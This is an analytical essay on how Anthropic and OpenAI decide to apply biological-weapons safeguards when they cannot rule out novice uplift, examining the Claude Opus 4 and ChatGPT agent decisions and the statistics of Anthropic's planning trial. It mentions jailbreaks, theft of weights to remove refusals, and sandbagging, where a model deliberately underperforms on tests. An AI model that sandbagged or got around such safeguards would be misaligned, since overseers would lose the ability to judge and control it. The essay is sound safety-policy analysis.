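# "Cannot rule out": uncertainty about biological uplift as a trigger for AI safeguards

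## Background: capability thresholds and the safeguards attached to them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, are trained on a great deal of published biology and can explain laboratory work. This mostly helps students and researchers. The worry is that a capable enough model could also coach someone with little training through making a biological weapon. AI companies try to manage this risk, and a few others of similar size, through safety policies they write and publish themselves. A typical policy names a dangerous ability in advance, commits the company to testing new models for it, and sets out the protections required once a model has it.

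Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the first such policy in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and nine of the twelve used capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that first proposed the idea. The policies began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they define and assess their thresholds.

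### The if-then commitment

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, gives the general form of these conditional promises: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays release, or even further development, until they are. In one of the primer's examples, a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, and its developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect the dangerous capability soon can expect protections soon, while people who doubt it will ever arrive have agreed to little more than running tests.

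The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect in May 2025 defines a capability threshold as a prespecified level of ability at which existing protections leave meaningfully more risk and the company must move to a higher set. Anthropic groups these protections into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Until May 2025, every Claude model ran under ASL-2, the baseline.

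Anthropic first checks whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it assessed in full. A model qualifies if it represents a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting have accumulated. It then goes through a comprehensive assessment. Staff map how an attacker could plausibly use the model, test for the skills involved, and try hard to draw out its best performance. Where they can, they test a "helpful-only" version, which has its refusals removed, because an attacker might steal the model or jailbreak the public version (use clever prompting to get past its restrictions). Staff report their findings, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision.

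OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a similar process. Every covered model goes through automated tests, and OpenAI chooses in advance which scores count as warning signs. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. The group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decisions. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the High level in a risk category until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, Critical, safeguards are also required during development.

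Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic uses a single test score to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI calls for a holistic judgement based on all the evidence. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The thresholds are written in ordinary language, so people have to judge whether imperfect test results show that a model has reached one.

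The 2025 decisions were based on earlier versions of both documents. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the July 2026 version keeps a novice threshold, now only for chemical and biological weapons, with a promise to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, notes that this promise holds whatever competitors do, while some other commitments that Anthropic used to make unilaterally are now recommendations to the whole industry. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August 2026.

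### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to carry out a harmful task with an AI model, compared with working without one. A model that repeats what any textbook contains may give accurate and alarming information and still provide almost no uplift. Researchers can express uplift as a ratio or as a difference, and the choice affects how large it appears. If novices complete 10% of a planning task unaided and 30% with a model, the uplift is threefold as a ratio and 20 percentage points as a difference, though they still fail at most of the task.

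The phrase "without one" needs a date, because the tools people routinely use keep improving. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), released with Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, measures success against what people could achieve with tools available in 2023. OpenAI's framework uses the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A fixed date keeps the baseline constant. If a company compared each new model only with the previous one, every gain could look small while the total gain over a world without such help kept growing.

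Uplift measured against a 2021 or 2023 baseline includes help that rival models already give, so a high figure does not show that one more release adds that much danger. OpenAI allows itself to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model at the High level without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the other developer.

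### Why the threshold is about novices

Anthropic calls its threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The policy's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to "create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Both thresholds therefore concern people with some technical background. They depend largely on the words "significantly" and "meaningful", which neither policy quantifies.

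Anthropic and OpenAI single out people with an ordinary science degree because they far outnumber the few people with the expertise to make a biological weapon. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would let more people attempt mass harm. Anthropic gives this as its reason, and adds that it sees no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace. OpenAI describes the risk as more likely and more frequent attacks by non-state groups using known agents. Help for people who are already skilled mostly falls under higher thresholds. Anthropic's CBRN-4 concerns state programmes with expert teams, and OpenAI's Critical level includes helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

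Other developers set slightly different thresholds. In the policies that METR compared, G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, refers to an individual with only introductory biology experience, while Microsoft uses a "medium-skilled actor" with, for example, a STEM education for its High level.

### Rule-out and rule-in evaluations

A direct test of the novice threshold would give people with modest training a laboratory and a model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes this experiment and explains why it is impractical, most obviously because it would produce real weapons. Researchers can approximate it with a harmless stand-in organism that poses similar technical problems, but such studies are expensive and slow. Most tests therefore give the model an easier task, such as answering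 biology questions or helping a person answer them.

Anthropic divides its tests into two types. If a model does poorly on a rule-out evaluation, the company can conclude that it lacks the ability and is below the threshold. A rule-in evaluation sets a higher bar, and a good result shows that the model has crossed the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out evaluations. Rule-in evaluations are much harder to carry out because they typically involve trials in which participants attempt a task with and without the model.

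Failing a rule-out test is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but passing one does not show that the model has it. A model that cannot answer examination questions about growing a virus is very unlikely to be able to guide a beginner through growing one. A model that answers them all may or may not be able to, since the work also takes practised hands, materials and the ability to recover from mistakes. Cheap tests were enough while models were weak and failed them, but they cannot settle whether a model that passes could guide a beginner.

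Some of Anthropic's tests use separate cutoffs for ruling a capability threshold out and ruling it in. On a set of long virology tasks, a score below 50% rules out the ASL-3 threshold, and a score above 80% counts towards ruling it in. Scores in between call for further evaluation.

A low score is only as reliable as the testers' effort to draw out the model's abilities. OpenAI treats the result of any one-off attempt as a lower bound, since better prompting or tools may reveal more later. A high score can also mislead if the model saw similar questions in training and is repeating memorised answers. Because most tests are easier than the real task, a policy can leave a buffer, as the Carnegie Endowment primer points out, so that the company acts when tests suggest the dangerous ability is fairly near, before it is clearly present.

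### What the safeguards do and do not try to stop

ASL-3 includes deployment safeguards against misuse by users and security safeguards against theft of the model's weights (its numerical parameters). Someone who steals the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

Under ASL-2, Anthropic already trained its models to refuse dangerous requests. The main addition under ASL-3, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), is a set of separate language models called Constitutional Classifiers, which check Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of harmful content. Anthropic defined prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated synthetic examples of each, and trained the classifiers on these examples. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Slower monitoring systems review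 the traffic afterwards, and a bug bounty pays outside researchers who find ways around the safeguards. When someone does, Anthropic can generate many variants of the attack and train a classifier to block them, which it aims to do within days to weeks. Vetted organisations can get exemptions.

Anthropic counts more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must authorise access to the model weights, and because the weights are so large, limits on outgoing data make them slow to copy out of a secure system. In its policy, Anthropic expected that meeting the security standard would occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

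ASL-3 does not cover misuse unrelated to these weapons, and it is not meant to block single, commonly available facts, such as a chemical formula. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that work reliably across many questions, rather than trying to defeat every jailbreak. It does so because its consultations with biosecurity experts suggested that AI would add to the danger mostly through long, repeated assistance. The security standard does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, because Anthropic reasons that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase what they can do. It also does not cover employees with standing access to the systems that process the weights.

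OpenAI's High safeguards are broadly similar. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes them for ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out multi-step tasks. OpenAI sorts biological content into help with weaponisation, high-risk dual-use biology (practical help that could serve a vaccine project or a weapon) and low-risk dual-use biology (general scientific explanation). It trained the model to refuse the first and to withhold detailed, actionable help with dual-use work. A two-stage monitor also checks all the agent's traffic. A fast classifier flags biology-related content, then a slower reasoning model decides which category an answer falls into and whether the user may see it. People who try to use the agent to create a biological threat face a ban and, in extreme cases, a report to law enforcement. General explanations remain available to everyone, and OpenAI was building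 a programme to give vetted life-science customers a less restricted version.

Filters like these get in the way of legitimate work. OpenAI tuned its monitors to catch as much as possible and accepted more false alarms. On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning model caught about 84% of the content in the dangerous categories, and about 35% of what it flagged fell outside them. Ordinary traffic is easier to classify, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a working biologist runs into the filter. But they do show that the safeguards burden legitimate users, so a company needs some reason to impose them.

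### Two decisions in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the novice threshold, but wrote that it could not clearly rule this out. It called the decision to use ASL-3 precautionary and provisional. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, stayed at ASL-2.

On 17 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with the High safeguards active. It said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, and it repeated the wording for GPT-5. An if-then commitment ties safeguards to a capability, but both companies had applied the safeguards before determining whether their models had the capability.

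## What the determination asserts, and what it does not

A cannot-rule-out determination is a decision to apply a threshold's safeguards because the company has not shown that its model is below the threshold. This finding is about the evidence, so it can change even if the model does not. For example, a better test might show clearly whether the model is above or below the threshold.

### Three verdicts, two responses

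A company that tests a model against a threshold can show that the model is below it, show that it is above it, or do neither. In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4 below the novice threshold and Claude Opus 4 below the next one up, CBRN-4. It did not determine whether Opus 4 was above or below the novice threshold.

Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is above the threshold. Suppose a company treats the model as shown to be below the threshold when *p* is at most a small number *a*, as shown to be above it when *p* is at least a large number *b*, and as unresolved in between. If *a* is 5% and *b* is 95%, a model with a 10% chance of being above the threshold is unresolved, and so is one with a 90% chance. These numbers are illustrative, since neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's gives any.

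The safeguards attached to a threshold are either required or not, so a policy has to treat an unresolved model as either below the threshold or above it. Treating it as below keeps the weaker protections until someone proves the model is dangerous, while treating it as above applies the stronger ones until someone proves it is safe. Criminal courts take the first approach when they acquit a defendant whose guilt is unproven, and drug regulators take the second when they refuse a medicine whose maker has not shown it to be safe. The right approach depends on whether it is worse to leave a dangerous model unprotected or to put filters on a harmless one, which test results cannot settle.

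A developer can still rule out the need for stronger safeguards when a model scores between the rule-out and rule-in cutoffs on some tests. Sonnet 4 scored in that range on both of Anthropic's long virology tasks, and Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 after weighing the model's other results.

### Four statements that are easy to confuse

| Statement | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed | *p* is at least *b* | In a controlled trial, beginners complete a realistic, harmless stand-in for the work with the model and fail without it |
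| Probably crossed | *p* is above 50% | Experts who review the test results put the chance at 70%, but nobody has run such a trial |
| Not shown to be below | *p* is above *a* | Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 |
| No definitive evidence of crossing | *p* is below *b* | ChatGPT agent in July 2025 |

Being unable to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold does not imply that it probably has. Anthropic could not rule this out for Opus 4, but it could still have thought that the model was probably harmless.

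Anthropic's phrase means that it has no proof of safety, and OpenAI's means that it has no proof of danger. Both are true of any model whose *p* lies between *a* and *b*. Anthropic asserted both about Opus 4, since it also wrote that it had not determined that the model had passed the threshold. OpenAI's phrase alone would be just as true of a plainly harmless program. It suggests a real possibility of danger only because OpenAI added safeguards at the same time.

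*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a 2025 post from the AI Lab Watch blog, reads OpenAI as saying that the agent might have High capability, and agrees. But the post argues that OpenAI had not ruled this out for earlier models either. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and according to the post OpenAI never explained why this did not amount to meaningful uplift. The agent performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. If the post is right, "no definitive evidence" was equally true of both models, so it cannot explain why only the agent got the safeguards.

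If no suitable test exists, both phrases are true by default, because nobody has shown that the model is below the threshold or has definitive evidence that it is above. Common sense can settle the question for a spelling checker, but not for a new frontier model. In that case an outsider learns very little from the phrases unless the company also explains what it tested and what changed. Anthropic's statement about Opus 4 was more informative because the company had been able to conclude that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3.

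### Where Anthropic's policy puts the burden of proof

Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force in May 2025, allowed Anthropic to deploy a model in two situations. Either the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for ASL-2 to be appropriate, or it had passed the current threshold, ASL-3 was in place and Anthropic had checked that nothing stronger was needed. The policy dealt separately with a model whose position was unknown. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, the policy committed it to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold." From October 2024, the burden was therefore on Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold.

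That case has to cover more than the model's present abilities. Anthropic must argue that it has not overlooked any threat that carries substantial risk, and informally forecast how far test results might improve before the next full assessment. Because someone might fine-tune the model or steal it, Anthropic must also show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold even if a moderately resourced group improves it. A model could therefore fail this test even if everyone agrees, correctly, that it is below the threshold today.

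The policy does not define how far below the threshold is far enough. Anthropic's earlier testing method included a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped it in October 2024 because it judged the science of evaluations too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Under a footnote, if a model is "just barely below" the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer may limit further training until ASL-3 is ready.

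Supporters of the Opus 4 decision argued that a company should act on a danger it cannot rule out, even if it cannot prove the danger exists. In their view, a competent risk manager who does not know whether a danger is present acts as if it is until they learn otherwise, because waiting for proof would mean treating ignorance as evidence of safety.

But the rule only has force if the people applying it are willing to admit that they cannot rule something out. In a later policy update, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a different threshold, while acknowledging that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model because it did not want to rely on those assessments alone, but it still treated the threshold as ruled out. GovAI notes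 that the 2026 rewrite only recommends that the industry give a "strong argument" against a significant rise in catastrophic risk at certain thresholds.

### Was ASL-3 an obligation or a choice?

Anthropic described the step as both a requirement and a choice. The system card lists ASL-3 as the standard "required" for Opus 4. In its announcement, Anthropic explained that it must apply the higher standard to any model it has not found to be sufficiently far below the threshold. It then wrote that it had "proactively decided" to launch Opus 4 under ASL-3, and that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". The policy has the same ambiguity. It includes a sentence about acting as though the model has passed the threshold, and a footnote to that sentence describes a period in which Anthropic cannot rule out the risk and so would "choose to implement" the safeguards.

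Part of the confusion comes from two senses of "require". A model's capabilities require ASL-3 if the model is dangerous enough to need it, and Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 was. The policy requires ASL-3 if Anthropic cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so the policy required ASL-3 for the launch.

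According to its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic decided to start putting the protections in place before any model needed them, because it saw a growing risk that upcoming models would reach the threshold. It may also have chosen ASL-3 for Opus 4 before finishing the assessment, when no finding yet required it. "Proactive" fairly describes these choices. But once Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the threshold, releasing Opus 4 under ASL-2 would have broken its policy.

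Whether ASL-3 was required or voluntary matters if something goes wrong, because Anthropic could argue that none of the following rules applied to a voluntary measure. When a model requires ASL-3 and the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic must use interim measures that give the same level of assurance. If it cannot, it must withdraw the model or, where the problem is security, delete the weights. It also may not train equally or more capable models until the security standard is in place, and it must notify a US government body that a model needs more than ASL-2. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and roughly once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures.

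Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 "has not surpassed" the threshold. The policy is stricter, requiring a model to be sufficiently far below the threshold to return to ASL-2. A model just below the threshold could therefore meet the announcement's condition but not the policy's.

Outsiders had little power to insist on the stricter reading. Where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what it means, and the same two people make the capability decision. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in the newsletter *Obsolete* on the day of the release, points out that Anthropic judges its own compliance and that the only penalty for a breach would be damage to its reputation.

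### "Reached" and "treated as reached"

In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4, including the tests that would give early warning of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. The *Obsolete* article mainly argues that Anthropic released Opus 4 without having done so, since the 2025 policy contained higher capability thresholds but not the promised warning tests. In the comments, a confused reader asked how a model that had "reached ASL-3" differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had, and whether the distinction meant that Anthropic had technically kept its promise.

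The policy applies the same safeguards whether a model has reached a capability threshold or Anthropic only acts as though it has. But the distinction matters for a promise that takes effect only when a model has actually reached a level, because a company could leave its models' status unresolved for years and never have to keep the promise. Anthropic did not rely on this distinction to defend itself. Its spokesperson told *Obsolete* that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. That revision also changed the term ASL, which had referred to both models and safeguards, to refer only to safeguards. Strictly speaking, a model therefore no longer reaches ASL-3. Anthropic applies ASL-3 when a model reaches a capability threshold or when the company acts as though it has.

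OpenAI's wording also shifted. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had decided to "treat this launch as High capability". Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By* (2025), called the agent the first model "we classified as 'High' capability for biorisk". In a more careful remark reported by Fortune (2025), he said that OpenAI could not "say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". "Classified" may only mean that OpenAI put the model in a category to apply safeguards, but many readers would take it to mean that OpenAI had found the capability.

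### OpenAI's framework has no rule for doubt

After reviewing a model's test results, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can determine that the model has crossed a threshold or that it has not, or it can postpone the decision by asking for deeper research. The framework has no rule for what happens if the research is finished and the answer is still unclear, and no equivalent of Anthropic's promise to act as though the model has crossed the threshold.

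Doubt about a model's capabilities does have smaller effects. OpenAI tests any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards do not address. If a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold, the company starts work on safeguards before making a formal determination. If a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately performs worse on tests than it could, OpenAI must find a way to overcome this or use a conservative upper estimate of the model's true performance.

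Whether OpenAI was obliged to use the High safeguards for ChatGPT agent is therefore less clear than in Anthropic's case. OpenAI's framework sets no standard of proof. It required the safeguards if the advisory group found that the agent had crossed the threshold, even on evidence that was strong but not definitive, but not if the group remained unsure. OpenAI's statement that it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach" fits better with the group being unsure. The statement leaves outsiders uncertain which requirements OpenAI had accepted, and the AI Lab Watch post criticizes OpenAI for not making clear whether it had also met its High standard for security.

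OpenAI's chief executive or a designee can also decide without the advisory group, although the board can reverse the decision. Before deploying, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, handles uncertainty differently. Its rules for the most advanced models appear in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign the Code define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do. A company may proceed with a release only if it has determined that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. If it has not, it must first take measures such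 as restricting the release or adding safeguards, and then assess the risk again. As in Anthropic's policy, the burden is on showing safety, but under the Code the company has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, so a very capable model can pass if its safeguards are good enough.

The Code requires an "appropriate" safety margin for uncertainty but does not specify its size. The margin is needed in case the model improves after testing, testers failed to draw out its full abilities, or users get around its safeguards. It also has to reflect how accurate similar assessments have been. A company with weak tests therefore needs a wider margin, and it must explain the margin to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. Companies also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a technology policy centre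 at Georgetown University, stresses that they have to set that level in advance, so that they cannot raise it as a release approaches.

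## The evidence behind the Claude Opus 4 decision

Anthropic published more about its biological testing than its competitors. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, compared eight companies for the research group Epoch AI. They counted ten biological tests for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic had already written in the system card for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

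Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 during training, including helpful-only ones, and reported all the scores to its decision-makers. Most of the published figures come from the final models.

### The planning trial

In the most direct test, a controlled trial, Anthropic recruited participants through two contracting firms and gave groups of 8 to 10 up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Nobody did any laboratory work. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

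Trials like this are rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies and credited only Anthropic with such a trial, although Ho and Berg also mention a text-based trial of Meta's older Llama 3.

The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reports uplift as a ratio, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The gains over the control group are 17 and 38 percentage points.

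In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated uplift of 2.8 or less as an acceptable level of risk and uplift of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged its result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the ASL-3 threshold.

Every participant's plan contained critical errors, including the plans written with Opus 4. Anthropic's later essay *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that people using the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of these errors than the control group. A plan with one fatal error still fails, but an attacker with months to spare has a better chance of finding and fixing one error than several.

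The trial may also understate what a determined attacker could get from the model, because participants had only two days and received no guidance on how to use their tools. On the other hand, they did not have to obtain materials, do hands-on work or keep going after a failed experiment.

### How precise the ratios are

Anthropic reports average scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group, 42% ± 11% for Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13% for Opus 4, but does not define the ± figures in its account of the trial. They could be standard deviations, which measure how much individual scores varied, or they could be standard errors or 95% confidence intervals, which measure uncertainty about a group's average.

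Suppose they are standard deviations and each group had nine people. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size, so for both the control group and the Opus 4 group it is 13 ÷ √9, or about 4.3 points. That is 17.3% of the control average and 6.9% of the Opus 4 average. For a ratio of two independent averages, these relative errors combine on a logarithmic scale as follows:

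√(0.173² + 0.069²) ≈ 0.186

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, and e^(1.96 × 0.186) is about 1.44. Dividing and multiplying 2.53 by 1.44 gives a range of roughly 1.8 to 3.6. This range includes Anthropic's line of 2.8, so the trial could not show that Opus 4's uplift was below it. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives roughly 1.2 to 2.5, which is entirely below the line. Correcting for small groups widens both ranges slightly but changes neither conclusion.

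The other readings of ± give wider ranges:

| If ± is | Sonnet 4 uplift, 95% range | Opus 4 uplift, 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| a standard deviation | 1.2 to 2.5 | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| a 95% confidence interval | 0.9 to 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| a standard error | 0.5 to 5.3 | 0.8 to 7.6 |

If the figures are standard errors, the trial rules out neither model and does not show that either one helped. But this reading is hard to believe, because with nine people it implies a standard deviation of 39 points around the control group's average of 25%. On a scale from 0 to 100%, that would require a couple of people with only the internet to score close to full marks and nearly everyone else to score close to zero.

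The ± figures are quite possibly confidence intervals, in which case Sonnet 4's range extends just past 2.8. The trial therefore rules out a value of 2.8 or more for Sonnet 4 with 95% confidence only if the figures are standard deviations. Anthropic could settle the matter by defining them.

### Where the lines of 2.8 and 5 came from

The control group scored 25%, so reaching the upper line of fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%. Ho and Berg point out that this makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic has not published the range of possible scores or the rubric. If 100% is the maximum, uplift could not have exceeded fourfold, and no model could have reached the upper line.

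The system card for Sonnet 3.7 helps to explain the oddity. Anthropic derived both thresholds for a "real-world" uplift trial, then adopted similar ones for its text-based trial to be conservative. A fivefold increase is possible when an unaided novice has a very small chance of success, but not when the novice already earns a quarter of the marks.

For the Sonnet 3.7 trial, Anthropic had also registered a simpler standard in advance. An average of 80% in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, and an average below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. The Claude 4 card retains the 80% figure as an alternative threshold, "raw uplift ≥ 0.8", without explaining it.

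The control group averaged 25%, so the 2.8-fold threshold corresponds to an average score of 70%. Participants using Opus 4 averaged 63%, which is 7 points below that threshold and 17 points below the 80% mark. Those using Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, which is below 50%. The older standard therefore separates the two models as Anthropic did, although Anthropic did not give this as its reason. It would not have cleared Sonnet 3.7 as easily, because the two groups using that model averaged 50% and 57%.

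The grading also changed between the two trials. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Sonnet 3.7. Deloitte's updated rubric reduced this by more than a quarter, to 1.53, but the thresholds of 2.8 and 5 did not change. As a crude extrapolation, if the old rubric had raised Opus 4's score in the same proportion, the model would have scored about 3.5 and crossed the lower threshold.

A more basic difficulty is that the ratio of two scores doesn't show how much a model raises the chance of success. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all go right, and a person's score is the chance of getting each step right. Raising the score from 25% to 63%, a 2.5-fold uplift, raises the chance of completing the project from about one in a million to about one in a hundred, roughly a ten-thousandfold increase. But if every plan contains a fatal error that neither the person nor the model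 can find, the same uplift in score leaves the chance at zero.

Anthropic writes that it is unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world, and that its best estimates come from a probabilistic model, which the system card does not describe. In Perrigo's TIME article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, says this modelling suggested that a novice "might" be able to produce a pandemic virus with Claude Opus 4's help.

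### The other tests

| Test | Anthropic's line | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8, significant risk from 5 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
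| Weapons knowledge questions | At least expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four sets | Approaching human level | Human level on three sets |
| Expert red-teaming | No fixed line | Some improvement, too little to increase harm | Substantially greater risk at some stages |

In the long virology tasks, the model works alone with software tools and must complete every step accurately. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task, above the threshold that counts towards ruling the capability in, and 72% on the second, between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds. Anthropic attributes the improvement over Sonnet 3.7 mainly to the computational design part of the tasks, which is quite different from coaching a beginner at a laboratory bench.

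Crossing the 80% line did not settle whether the model was above the capability threshold. Anthropic explains in the later system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the lines for individual tests are only reference points, so even a rule-in result does not automatically place a model above a threshold.

The virology scores also favor the models, because they count the best result or any success in five attempts. This makes sense for estimating the most a model can do, but a novice may not know which of five answers is right. On a different test, a set of "creative biology" questions, Anthropic preferred the average score, arguing that an attacker could not tell which answers were correct. Opus 4 averaged 45% on those questions and reached 81% when Anthropic counted its best answer out of 30.

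The virology questions with images come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and cover problems that arise in laboratory work. Experts averaged 22.1%. All the recent Claude models, including Sonnet 3.7, had scored higher, so Anthropic considered the test saturated, meaning that models now score too well for it to rule anything out. Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower than Sonnet 3.7.

Deloitte wrote the 33 weapons knowledge questions, and outside experts graded the answers. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the human experts on 17 questions, far short of the required 27, so this test could not have distinguished the two models. The required score is also remarkably high. Two equally good experts would each beat the other on about half the questions, so a model that wins 17 out of 33 is roughly level with people who hold doctorates in the field, and the novice threshold does not require a model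 to outperform them. Stein-Perlman, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), another post from the AI Lab Watch blog, calls the required scores for this test and the planning trial "absurd".

Anthropic warns that the grading of these questions is unreliable. For example, the Sonnet 3.7 card reports a score of 17 out of 33 for that model, while the Claude 4 card reports 18.

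The laboratory biology questions come from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark. Opus 4 matched or beat people on three of the four question sets but did much worse at interpreting scientific figures, so it did not meet Anthropic's threshold. However, Anthropic had already declared the benchmark saturated and no longer valid for ruling out ASL-3 when it assessed Sonnet 3.7. Stein-Perlman notes that the Claude 4 system card does not mention this.

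Anthropic also tested whether models could get past DNA suppliers' safety screening. Every model completed some parts of the task, but none completed all of it.

The red-teaming showed a clearer difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 than most of the scores did. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days trying to get help from the models, then judged whether release without ASL-3 would meaningfully increase the risk. They found substantially greater risk from Opus 4 at some stages of acquiring a weapon, and found that Sonnet 4 had improved, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic also reports that several outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. This is expert opinion without a fixed standard, but it covers extended conversations, which multiple-choice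 questions cannot.

The higher threshold, CBRN-4, was easier to rule out. An expert who spent two days looking for help with novel weapons found that Opus 4 gave some uplift in at least one place, but no more than a helpful-only version of Sonnet 3.7 did. On four of six computational biology tasks, all the models scored clearly below the rule-out line. Some of the higher scores on the other two were hard to interpret, because models could find answers in published papers or recall them from training. The creative biology questions had no clear passing score, so Anthropic treated them as weak evidence.

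### Why Opus 4 and not Sonnet 4

Anthropic would have cleared both models if it had mechanically applied the 2.8 line, and neither if it had mechanically applied the 50% virology line. It cleared Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4, so its decision must have depended on how it weighed the results together.

The Opus 4 decision is fairly easy to defend. Under Anthropic's policy, a model has to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was only 10% below the 2.8 line, and the trial was too small to distinguish the two figures. One virology score was above the rule-in line, and the red-teamers were worried. The main evidence against the capability was critical failures in the plans and weak results on some knowledge questions.

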